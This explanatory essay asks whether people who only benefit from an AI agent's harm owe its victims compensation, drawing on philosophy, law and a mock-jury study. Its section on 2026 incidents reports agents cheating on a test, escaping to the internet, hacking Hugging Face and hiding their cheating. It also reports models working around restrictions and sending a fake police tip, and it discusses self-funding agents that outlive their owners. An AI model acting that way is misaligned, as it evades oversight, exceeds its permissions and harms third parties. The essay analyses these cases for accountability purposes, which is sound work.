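# Should those who merely benefit from an AI agent's harm have to pay for it?

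## What does it mean to benefit from an AI agent's harm without being responsible for it?

The beneficiary-pays principle holds that innocently gaining from a wrong or harm can by itself create a duty to its victim. Philosophers have mostly debated it in connection with large historical injuries. Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, mentions affirmative action, reparations for colonialism and the costs of climate change as disputes in which it has come up. In such cases the people who did the damage are often dead, or did not know what they were doing, while others remain better off because of it. AI agents can quickly create a similar situation when they move someone's money without any person having decided that they should, and a third party ends up richer.

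Whether that third party owes the victim anything is a question of corrective justice, which concerns repairing particular losses rather than the overall distribution of wealth. A government could tax everyone who profits from AI and use the proceeds to compensate victims. Butt sets such schemes aside because they would not settle what one person owes another. Butt starts from societies as they are, where people mostly bear their own losses unless someone can give a specific reason why another person should bear them.

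*What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?* (Bazargan-Forward 2020) sets out a version of the principle in which the beneficiary owes compensation solely because she benefited. Her duty does not depend on her having caused the wrong, sought the gain or been part of the wrongdoer's plans. Bazargan-Forward and Butt both have a human wrongdoer in mind. Butt thinks the principle could be extended to harms that nobody wrongly inflicted, but accepts that this would need a different rationale.

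### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as payments, messages or trades, without a person approving each one. For example, an agent can send a letter itself, while a chatbot only drafts it for the user to send. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that when an agent fails, it may do harm before anyone has had a chance to step in. The developer builds the AI model or agent, and the deployer puts it to use, though one company can do both.

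Agents that handle money matter most for questions about gains. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, uses the term "autonomous financial agent" only for software built on a language model that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and carries out transactions without needing human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and payment networks. This definition excludes trading tools that wait for the user to click "confirm" and older trading bots that follow fixed rules.

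An agent whose cryptocurrency wallet lets it spend without approval may still be easy to stop. Some companies advertise these wallets as making agents autonomous, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that whoever administers the servers can still stop the agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) adds that today's agents typically run on computing power that a human operator supplies. The paper treats as a near-term possibility an agent that could earn money and reliably turn it into more computing power, and so would no longer depend on any one user.

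In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that finds its own funding, pays its own server bills, keeps running for years after its owner has died, and then harms someone. A search for the responsible person would find no one. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

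Ownerless agents are the extreme case, but responsibility can be unclear even when an agent has a living owner. In Farrar (2026), *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes one person's task passing through thousands of subagents, until no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided anything. The article also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source platform. This surprised OpenAI, but there was still an obvious party to ask for an explanation, so surprise alone does not create a responsibility gap.

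### Five connections to a harm

People can mean several things when they call someone "responsible" for a harm. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) uses the philosopher David Miller's list of reasons why one party may be the one who ought to help another, including having caused the trouble, being to blame for it, being especially able to fix it, benefiting from it, and belonging to the same community as the victim. For AI agents, it helps to replace community with control, which gives five relations to a harm: causing it, controlling what caused it, being at fault, being able to pay, and benefiting.

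*The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability* (Couto 2018) describes a road accident that separates most of these. Elisabeth pushes Betty into the road just as Adam rides past on his motorcycle, and then leaves the country. Adam is riding with proper care, but he hits Betty and injures her badly. Betty misses the final interview for a job she would have won, and it goes to Jennifer, the only other candidate. Elisabeth is at fault, Adam caused the injury but is blameless, and Jennifer has a better job because of the injury but did nothing to cause it.

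The example can be extended to show the other two connections, ability to pay and control. A millionaire watching from the pavement could easily afford Betty's hospital bills but has no other link to the accident. If the motorcycle had been self-driving and a technician could have halted it remotely, the technician would have had control, which Bengio and colleagues define as the ability to influence what a system does, including by adjusting or halting it. The technician could still be innocent, since they may have had only half a second to react.

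When an AI agent causes harm, five different parties may be connected to it in five different ways. For example, the deployer started the agent, a hosting company could have switched it off, the developer skipped a test that would have exposed the danger, an insurer has the money to pay, and an investor collects the earnings. In an ordinary business dispute, one firm usually fills several of these roles, so nobody needs to ask which role explains why it should pay. A deployer who profited from an agent and was also careless in supervising it owes compensation for the carelessness, and the profit may be irrelevant.

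A decision-maker is a person or organisation that chose the harmful act, or can fairly be held answerable for it through control, foresight or carelessness. A mere beneficiary gains from a harm without having caused, controlled, sought or carelessly allowed it. Jennifer is a mere beneficiary, but an investor would not be one if they learned that an agent was robbing people and kept quiet so that the payments would continue.

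Benefit might also matter without being decisive. Collins thinks that the various connections can add up, and that their weight changes with the circumstances. If an injured mountaineer needs carrying, the strongest member of the team should go down with him. If he is only shaken, his closest friend may be the better choice, and if a teammate caused the injury, that may be reason enough to send the teammate. Similarly, having benefited from a harm could be enough to give someone a duty when they already had other reasons to help, but not enough to create a duty alone. The words "by itself" make the beneficiary-pays principle stronger than this, so it has to be tested on cases like Jennifer's, where only the benefit connects her to Betty's loss.

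### Blame, duty and legal liability

To blame someone is to hold that they acted badly and had no excuse. A moral duty to repair requires someone to do something about a victim's loss, and legal liability means that a court can compel them to do so. The three often occur together, as when a vandal smashes a window, but any of them can occur without the others. For example, a driver who races through an empty village at night deserves blame, though there is nobody to compensate.

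The plainest example of a duty to repair without blame is a case of wine delivered to the wrong house. Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, suppose that the 1 on your neighbour's order form looked like a 7, so the driver left the wine with you at number 7. Nobody has done anything wrong, but you must still hand the wine over. The example shows that a person can owe something to another without being to blame. It does not establish the beneficiary-pays principle, because the wine belonged to your neighbour all along and the duty may come entirely from that ownership.

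Someone who innocently receives a benefit can still become blameworthy later. Goodin and Barry hold that innocent beneficiaries of wrongdoing do no wrong by receiving the gain, but do wrong if they find out where it came from and keep it. They also think that people should take reasonable steps to find out. Butt likewise requires only that the beneficiary be innocent when the benefit arrives. "Innocent" therefore describes how someone got a gain and leaves open what they should do next.

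A moral duty can also exist where nobody may enforce it. Butt observes that if I promise to stand on one leg for an hour, I may be morally bound to try, but you may not use force to keep me there. Butt then distinguishes whether anybody could ever be justified in compelling a beneficiary to pay from whether the state should pass laws requiring payment. A person could accept compulsion in principle but reject the laws because they think courts would misjudge how much people had gained and leave some of them worse off than if the wrong had never happened. So even if it would be monstrous to sue Jennifer, she may still owe Betty something.

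The law often makes blameless people pay. Under strict liability, a person is liable for a loss without proof of fault. Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for a wrong done by another, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. The law of unjust enrichment, the area closest to the beneficiary-pays principle, reverses gains that someone received at another's expense without a good legal basis. For example, a bank customer who receives a stranger's money through a mistyped account number may have to return it, even if the customer acted honestly.

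### Giving up a gain and covering a loss

A beneficiary might have a duty only to give up the gain, or a duty to cover the victim's whole loss, which may be far larger than the gain.

Goodin and Barry give the example of a Harvard student whose father, without the student's knowledge, bribed an official to secure the place. The student is badly suited to Harvard and ends up only a little better off for having gone, while the applicant who lost the place has a much worse life as a result. Goodin and Barry think that if the student discovers the bribe years later, the student owes only the cash value of that small advantage, even though this comes nowhere near repairing the damage. They would make a wrongdoer pay the full amount, however heavy the burden, but an innocent beneficiary would pay no more than the gain. The rest must come from somewhere else, perhaps public funds.

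Lawyers distinguish restitution from disgorgement. Restitution means giving back to the victim what one received at the victim's expense. Disgorgement means giving up a gain, whether or not it matches what the victim lost. The difference matters when the gain exceeds the loss, or when the victim has died or already received compensation. Couto reports that most defenders of the beneficiary-pays principle care about the victim's recovery, so they think the duty ends once the victim has recovered. A minority hold that the gain is tainted and that the beneficiary should not keep it even then.

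Either way, measuring the gain requires a baseline, which is the state of affairs we compare with a person's position to decide whether, and by how much, that person benefited. Couto gives an example in which a wrong leads to a gain but no net benefit. A stone thrown into Anna's garden also damages the boundary with her neighbour Leïla, and Leïla finds a piece of gold because of the damage, worth exactly enough to make up for her trouble. The wrong to Anna brought Leïla the gold, but Leïla is no better off than before the stone landed, so she owes nothing under the principle.

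The benefit also becomes harder to measure over time, because an honest recipient may spend the money before learning where it came from. Many legal systems recognise a defence called change of position, which reduces what recipients must repay if they spent the gain in good faith.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its figures are round for convenience. An AI agent earns money online and pays for its own computing power. The company that operated it has dissolved, and the agent is still running. Without any person having chosen or foreseen it, the agent takes $100,000 from V, who owns a small business. V has to close for a while and loses another $30,000 of trade, which brings V's total loss to $130,000. Three others come out of the affair with something:

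- A holds a passive claim to the agent's earnings, with no say in what the agent does. The agent pays A $60,000 of V's money. Before learning the source, A spends $20,000 on a holiday that A would not otherwise have taken.
- B is a rival of V's. While V is closed, B gains $25,000 in custom.
- C sells computing power. The agent pays C the remaining $40,000 of V's money, and C supplies computing power worth that sum.

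None of the three knew about the taking, wanted it or could have prevented it. A's claim is the least familiar of these arrangements, but related arrangements exist in current markets. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* describes crypto tokens that customers use to pay for AI services and that investors also hold, hoping for a return. The sector is still small, at roughly 1–2% of the total crypto market.

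A seems the most exposed to a claim, having received V's own money and given nothing for it at the time. But A was honest, and spent part of the money on a holiday A would never otherwise have bought. Should A have to repay the full amount, or should the holiday reduce what A owes? The argument against a reduction is that A enjoyed the holiday and V in effect paid for it.

C also received V's money and gave full value for it. Perhaps C, like Leïla, gained nothing. Or perhaps we should compare C's position with a month in which its machines stood idle, in which case some of the payment was profit. C also kept the agent running, which might matter if C had known what the agent was doing.

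B took none of V's money. Customers went to B because V was closed, as they would have if a burst pipe had closed it, and nobody ordinarily expects a shop to compensate a flooded competitor. Yet B, like Jennifer, is better off only because someone else was harmed. If benefit alone can create a duty, B's supporters need to explain why it doesn't create one here.

V's lost trade raises a different problem. It is part of the harm on any view, but the agent never handled any of it, and B's extra trade is not equal to it. If A, B and C owe at most what they gained, V may be unable to recover the rest from anyone.

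## When can no decision-maker be found for what an AI agent did?

V would normally look for a decision-maker before asking A, B or C for anything. Someone who chose the harm, or carelessly allowed it, is a much more obvious person to pay than someone who only profited. But V's search could fail in four ways:

- V cannot find out who operated the agent.
- V knows who operated it, but the operator has dissolved or has no money.
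- Dozens of people helped to build and run the agent, and none of them contributed enough to seem responsible.
- V knows everyone involved, and all of them took proper care.

Each of these cases leaves V without compensation, but some may not be responsibility gaps. An operator who is hidden or bankrupt may be entirely to blame. V then has a problem of proof or solvency, which better records or compulsory insurance might solve. Only the crowd of small contributors and the blameless accident raise the possibility that nobody is responsible, and philosophers disagree about both.

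### Agents that nobody can trace

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, calls on other companies' models and consults an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI visits because the house has been getting online through nearby networks, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved part of the plan.

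AI agents are harder to count than people, who have one body each. Agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and what looks like one agent may be several copies of several models. Arbel and colleagues therefore distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human behind the agent. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with their own goals, so that the law could penalise only the agent that misbehaved. V mainly needs thin identification, because V wants someone to sue, however many agents took the money.

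Banks already do something similar under "Know Your Customer" rules, which tie transactions to identifiable people. For AI agents, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and humans would own. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate that identifies the owners. The owners could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so V could use the certificate to find them, but it wouldn't establish that they were at fault. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would avoid the scheme, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

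If an agent had no owner, V could trace its actions back as far as possible and still find no decision-maker. Accounts of such agents, including Leibo and colleagues' account of one that outlives its owner, are still mostly about the future.

Farrar describes a scheme by three Harvard researchers that classifies AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, while a system that steers a car is a pit bull, which is dangerous but has an owner. A harmless model that thousands of strangers have copied and modified is a fox. A dangerous system with no accountable owner is a wolf. Farrar presents the Hugging Face incident as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was running those agents, so they were closer to pit bulls that had escaped their owner's control.

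### Operators that have gone or cannot pay

The agent that harmed V had an operator, a company that has since dissolved. Closing a company does not make its earlier conduct blameless. If the directors closed it knowing that an agent with spending power would carry on without them, they were careless, and V's complaint is against them even if they have no money left. The example contains a responsibility gap only if the directors took sensible steps to stop the agent and those steps failed through bad luck.

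Maritime law already has a way to deal with absent owners. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country, behind a chain of shell companies. Leibo and colleagues explain that a claimant can sue the ship itself, and if the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's funds. This would help V only if the agent still had some, and in the example it has already passed all $100,000 to A and C, so its wallet might be empty.

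A victim can sometimes recover a bankrupt wrongdoer's share from other wrongdoers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite an American case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent parties were 10% and 40% at fault and a third could not pay. The court divided the missing share in proportion to their fault, so they owed 20% and 80% of the damages. This method cannot make a mere beneficiary pay, because a beneficiary's share of the fault is zero.

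Even a large company that is still trading may be unable to pay for all the harm its agents cause. A September 2026 brief by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI mentions losses too large for a single firm to cover among the difficulties of applying civil liability to advanced AI, as quoted in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026).

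### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known account of the responsibility gap in 2004. His argument starts from the idea that people are usually morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A machine that learns can behave in ways its makers neither chose nor could predict, so they may fail both conditions. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, because it is not a moral agent. That can leave nobody to hold responsible, even when it seems that someone should answer for the harm.

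Matthias thought that this threatened "the foundation of the liability concept in law" (quoted in Gogoshin, 2024, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*), but he also thought that society could not manage without such machines. Robert Sparrow reached the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007 and argued against using them.

The argument is weaker than it looks if it assumes that people have control only at the moment of harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare the makers of a machine to a drunk driver. The driver may be unable to steer properly by the time of the crash, but could have decided not to get into the car. The people who design, test and regulate a machine may likewise be to blame for something they did months earlier and miles away. Even if nobody expected V's agent to take the $100,000, somebody gave it the ability to move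 money, and V can ask whether that was sensible.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine did, but there is no human anyone can blame. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone. There cannot be a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone.

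This works against their definition, but it gives V little comfort. We can say more cautiously that V's loss *seems* to call for someone to answer for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would reply that it may only seem so because we imagine a human thief in the agent's place. They think a young child is often a better comparison, and we don't look for someone to blame every time a toddler breaks a vase. That seems right about blame, but somebody still has to bear the cost of the vase, and it isn't obvious that its owner should.

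In their view, the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a system has less control over its behaviour than it should, given the risks it imposes on others. Those who make and supervise the system have a duty to close the gap. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not, since everyone who drives imposes some small risk of this kind and we accept it. Better control would prevent many harms that people now attribute to unpredictable machines. Some accidents would still happen, and in those cases V could identify everyone involved and have no complaint against any of them.

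### Many contributors

In a company, harm may result from many small failures, each too trivial to justify blaming the person who made it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report that David Copp and Philip Pettit have responded that we can hold the company itself responsible. That helps when all the contributors work for one organisation, but not when an agent combines open-source code from hundreds of strangers with another firm's model and runs on a rented server.

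Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that cases with many contributors have too much responsibility rather than too little. Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver must answer to the parents. In general, a person is answerable for a harm they caused or contributed to, even without being at fault, if they had an obligation to guard against harms of that type.

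Kiener then applies this test to an accident with two contributors. Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road is clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both Carol and Dan must answer for it, and so must any engineers, testers, regulators and executives who also contributed. There may be so many of them that the victim cannot question them all, and picking out two or three would be arbitrary.

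This is a good reason to reject the idea that responsibility vanishes when enough people share it. But Kiener's contributors owe an explanation, an acknowledgement of their part in the harm and perhaps an apology. Kiener distinguishes this from strict liability and lets people avoid legal redress by showing that they were careful, so V could receive explanations and apologies from fifty people and still be $130,000 short.

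The test also distinguishes between V's three beneficiaries. A only held a claim to the proceeds, and B did nothing to bring about the taking, so neither has to answer for it. C did contribute in a sense, by selling the computing power that kept the agent running. It is harder to say whether C had any obligation to guard against theft by a customer's software, though a landlord who rents a room to a burglar does not usually have to answer for the burglaries.

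Having many contributors therefore does not automatically create a gap. If some of them were careless, V has people to blame, even if it is hard to decide how much each should pay. If they were all careful, V is in much the same position as someone harmed by one careful person.

### When everyone took care

The blameless accident is the only case that better records, more insurance among wrongdoers or a longer investigation would not resolve. Such accidents can also happen without AI. Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise with AI but denies that they are new or that they make matters much worse, partly because our practices of praise and blame were already flawed. On this view, we should worry more about the people and agendas behind AI than about preserving blame. V can accept all of this and still ask who should bear the loss, since people can have duties of repair without being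 to blame. A further question is whether a harm that nobody wrongly caused is a wrong at all.

The law can leave a victim without a defendant for narrower reasons. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something for which a human would be prosecuted, and that nobody might be liable under existing law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The same article describes bills in Congress that would make developers liable. Such a gap depends on how legislators wrote the statute. A company might have been careless without criminal intent, so the absence of a crime does not show that there was no decision-maker.

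### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented recent cases are less puzzling than the philosophical examples. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Between May and July 2026 they also communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, tried to hide their cheating and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. "No human directed the individual steps", according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page introducing a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The operator was known, even though the lack of human direction might suggest a responsibility gap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

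OpenAI also had warnings. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) pieces together a timeline, largely from the company's own disclosures. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access on 26 May. Monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the work on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 10 to 13 July. If this account is right, OpenAI's managers were decision-makers in the sense used here, because they could have stopped the agents and had reason to. However, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues are arguing a case, and in early November 2026 a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were still investigating.

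Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel's brief shifts culpability from the company to the model by treating the incident mainly as a failure of alignment. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), partly supports their view. It gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, then raises the more serious concern that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they are doing. Both could be true, since a company can be careless with an agent whose behaviour nobody fully understands. The company ought to take more care when that behaviour is less well understood.

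In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one incident, which Stanciuc also mentions, a model sent a fake tip to the police. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal. The operator was again known, because Anthropic was running the models itself.

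Both companies' incidents had identifiable operators, but they show how much identification can depend on the operator coming forward. Hugging Face made its breach public on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed four days later that its own models were involved. A large company with a reputation to protect has reasons to come forward that a small anonymous operator lacks.

### Who takes over the machine's share of the blame

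A jury that wants to blame the machine may have to decide what to do with that blame. American law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so a court cannot make it a defendant or order it to pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people respond to this by recruiting 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

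In the first phase, participants divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the final phase, they learned some of the legal rules that turn percentages of fault into money, and could revise their answers while a calculator displayed the result. None of the phases included a party who had merely benefited from the harm.

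Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of them. Participants did so in about a quarter of all judgments. They blamed the AI far more in the manuscript and deleted-data cases, where the deployer had helped to cause the harm, than in the other two.

Three people who judged the manuscript case began with the same figures: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Once the AI was out of the picture, they disagreed about who should take over its 15%:

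| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the deployer should inherit all of the AI's fault, as an employer takes on an employee's, then both the second and third people let some of it "leak" to the wrong parties. By that standard, 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%) showed leakage. If proportional scaling is acceptable, only the third person's answer counts as leakage, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The lower figure is safer to rely on because it does not assume that the deployer should absorb all the fault. But no comparison group answered twice without being told about the AI's legal status, so some of the movement may just be people changing their minds.

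Learning the legal rules made little difference to participants' judgments. Under some of these rules, one extra percentage point of fault can bar a victim from any compensation or make one defendant liable for the entire sum. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned about it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues therefore suggest letting victims recover their full entitlement from any careless deployer or user, because they doubt that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. This would protect victims when a user cannot pay, but it would not help them if the deployer and users were all careful, or if the victims themselves had been assigned the machine's share of the blame.

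That share could be expensive for V. Suppose a solvent but careless deployer turned up after all, and V had been slightly lax about security. Under a rule that deducts the victim's own percentage of fault, a juror who put 10% on V would leave V with $117,000 of the $130,000 loss. If the juror raised that to 25%, like the third person in the table, V would recover only $97,500, even though V's conduct was the same.

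## Why might an innocent beneficiary owe the victim anything?

If V finds no decision-maker who can pay, V can next ask those who ended up better off. Philosophers often credit Judith Jarvis Thomson with the idea that such people owe something, as Duus-Otterström (2017) notes. Thomson's 1973 article *Preferential Hiring* defended giving university jobs to women and black candidates over equally qualified white men. An obvious objection was that the young men who lost out had not wronged anyone. Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice* quotes Thomson's reply that few if any of them had, but "they have profited from the wrongs the community did". Many may have won school places because the rules kept others out. The rest at least had the confidence of people whose right to belong nobody questioned. Thomson concluded that it was not entirely inappropriate for them to bear the cost.

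Robert Fullinwider replied in 1975 with a counterexample. While you are on holiday, your neighbour pays a construction company to repave his driveway and leaves a note saying which driveway is his. An enemy of his swaps the note for one describing yours, and you come home to a new driveway at your neighbour's expense. Fullinwider thought the enemy owed your neighbour compensation, but you owed him nothing, even if the enemy had disappeared, because you never chose the benefit. Paying him would be generous. Fullinwider allowed that someone who knowingly accepts the proceeds of a wrong might be in a different position.

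Butt thinks the example is persuasive only because it offers a choice between paying for everything and paying nothing. Suppose the driveway cost £500. You would have refused to pay that, but you would happily have paid £200. Having to pay £500 would make you a victim too, since you would be worse off than if the enemy had stayed at home, but having to pay £200 would not. You could therefore owe your neighbour something without owing the full price. Goodin and Barry likewise cap what the Harvard student owes at the student's own gain.

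### The hedge cut into a peacock

Butt later revised the case to favour the principle as much as possible. Suppose you and your neighbour both have unruly hedges. While you are away on holiday, she hires a topiarist to cut hers into the shape of a peacock, and leaves £1,000 with a note. Her enemy switches the note, and the topiarist cuts your hedge instead. Before you left, you had written to the same topiarist to order a peacock for £1,000, but you forgot to post the letter. You come home and are delighted. You are holding an envelope of cash for the topiarist when your neighbour knocks, explains what happened and asks for the envelope.

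Each detail removes some other reason for paying or for refusing:

- Because you were on holiday, you could neither accept the work nor turn it down.
- Because the enemy switched the note, you had no part in the wrong.
- A new driveway contains materials that your neighbour paid for and might still own. A trimmed hedge does not, so your duty cannot come from her ownership, as it could when the wine went to the wrong house.
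- The unposted letter settles what the peacock is worth to you. If you pay £1,000, you end up where you had planned to be.
- The cash in the envelope means that you have not already spent the money on something else.

Some readers told Butt that the letter was almost a contract, even though it was in a drawer. Butt therefore offers a version without the letter, in which you had no plans for your hedge. You come home, mistake your own hedge for your neighbour's, and decide you would order one like it if it cost less than £2,000. If readers suspect that neighbours owe each other special favours, Butt suggests making the victim a stranger who lives some distance away.

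Even so, Butt reports that some people in his audiences find it obvious that you should hand over the envelope, while others strongly deny it. The example can't settle the matter alone. It is also much simpler than most real cases, because few beneficiaries have written down exactly what their gain is worth to them.

### What the Beneficiary Principle claims

Butt's Beneficiary Principle is that agents "can come to possess obligations to lessen or rectify the effects of wrongdoing" by other agents "through benefiting, involuntarily, from the wrongdoing in question". "Agents" here means people and groups, not AI agents. Butt does not claim that every such benefit creates a duty. The duty is also tied to the victim, so the principle is no reason to give up a gain if doing so would do nothing to repair the wrong.

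Anyone who argues that innocent beneficiaries can owe the victim something has two tasks, which Butt calls persuasion and limitation. They must convince a sceptic that benefiting from a wrong creates a duty in at least one case, and then explain which other cases are like it, since a single wrong can improve the lives of thousands of people in ways that seem to matter very little.

Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, give a good example of why the second task is necessary. A terrorist's bomb injures several people. A man who escapes into a nearby café meets a woman there, and they later start a very profitable business. They are richer because of the bomb, but it seems far-fetched that they owe the wounded a share of the profits.

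Butt's main limit is that the gain and the loss must both be "automatic effects" of the wrong. Butt's example is a circus performer who is tripped by his childhood bully. The performer decides that the world is against him, abandons a lucrative career and spends the rest of his life brooding. The bully wronged him, but most of his loss comes from his own decision. Similarly, if V could have reopened after a week but chose to stay closed for a year, the business B gained in the later months would not be an automatic effect of the theft.

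Butt also has an example for readers who find hedges too trivial. Four people live on an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the other three grow just enough. One of these three secretly diverts the island's underground river to boost her own crop, but she bungles it. She and one neighbour harvest nothing, while the other neighbour, to her own surprise, harvests 400 kilos. The culprit kills herself, and the neighbour with no crop will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos. The hard worker can spare it more easily, but Butt thinks the lucky neighbour should provide it.

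The philosopher David Miller's original list of reasons for assigning such duties did not include benefit, and Butt used the island case to argue for adding it. Lawford-Smith (2014), in *Benefiting from Failures to Address Climate Change*, reports that many people share the intuition that benefit can break a tie between two equally wealthy helpers. But somebody on the island has to help, so the case supports only the modest claim that benefit can help select who pays. Nobody has to rescue a person who is £1,000 short and still has an unruly hedge. The stronger claim, that benefit can create a duty nobody would otherwise have, therefore depends on cases like the peacock, where people disagree.

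People who do not share the intuition need an argument, and defenders have offered at least four. These arguments do not all support charging the same people.

### Condemning a wrong while keeping its proceeds

Suppose that a local bully steals a child's ball and throws it over your fence. You tell the child that the bully was wrong, that you wish he had not done it, and that you are keeping the ball. Butt uses this example to argue that a person cannot sincerely condemn a wrong and hold on to its proceeds. The argument has three premises:

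1. A moral person must be opposed to wrongdoing and its lasting effects, and not merely avoid committing it.
2. Anyone who opposes a wrong because of the harm it does should help to reverse that harm, if they can do so without becoming worse off than if the wrong had never happened.
3. An innocent beneficiary can do this by giving up the gain.

The second premise explains why the duty falls on beneficiaries and not on everyone who disapproves. A rich passer-by may also condemn the bully, but buying the child a new ball would leave the passer-by worse off than if there had been no theft. This premise is also the easiest to doubt, because someone could consistently believe that the wrong should not have happened and that only the wrongdoer has to put it right.

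If the argument works, the beneficiary must compensate the victim until either the victim's loss or the beneficiary's own gain is gone. The duty begins once the beneficiary has received the benefit and it is clear that no one else will repair the loss. Butt adds that a beneficiary who then delays unreasonably may owe something extra. The argument does not cover gains from someone else's plain bad luck, since there is no wrong to condemn.

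Butt thinks the duty is stronger when the wrongdoer meant to help the beneficiary. If your mother switched the note so that you would have a peacock, and then vanished leaving no assets, keeping the £1,000 would complete her plan. *Past emissions and distributive climate duties* (Gosseries, 2024) discusses a similar case by Duus-Otterström about three café owners. Andrew spreads a false rumour about Betty's café to impress Clare, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave gains as many customers as Clare because a natural event has made his street prettier. Duus-Otterström thinks Clare has more reason than Dave to help Betty, because Andrew's plan would succeed if Clare kept her gain.

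Gosseries points out that, on this reasoning, Clare would owe no more than Dave if Andrew had only wanted to hurt Betty. B would then owe V nothing, because nobody closed V's business to send B customers.

### Tainted title

The second argument starts from the gain itself, whatever the beneficiary's attitude to the wrong. According to *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, a paper on objections to the principle, Goodin's *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013) compares the benefits of wrongdoing to property with a tainted title. A title is tainted if somebody violated another person's rights at some point while the property was changing hands.

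The argument depends on the premise that someone with a tainted title to something must give it up, even if they acquired it innocently. This is plausible for stolen cars and mistaken payments. The argument also requires that jobs and competitive advantages can be tainted in the same way, which is less obvious because the victim may never have owned them.

The duty is one of disgorgement, or giving up the gain, and it begins once the holder learns where the gain came from. Goodin would return the gain to society's general pool of resources, which might do little for V unless the pool also paid for V's losses. Lawford-Smith goes further and argues that people should not keep material gains that result from the world not going as it should, even where no one is culpable.

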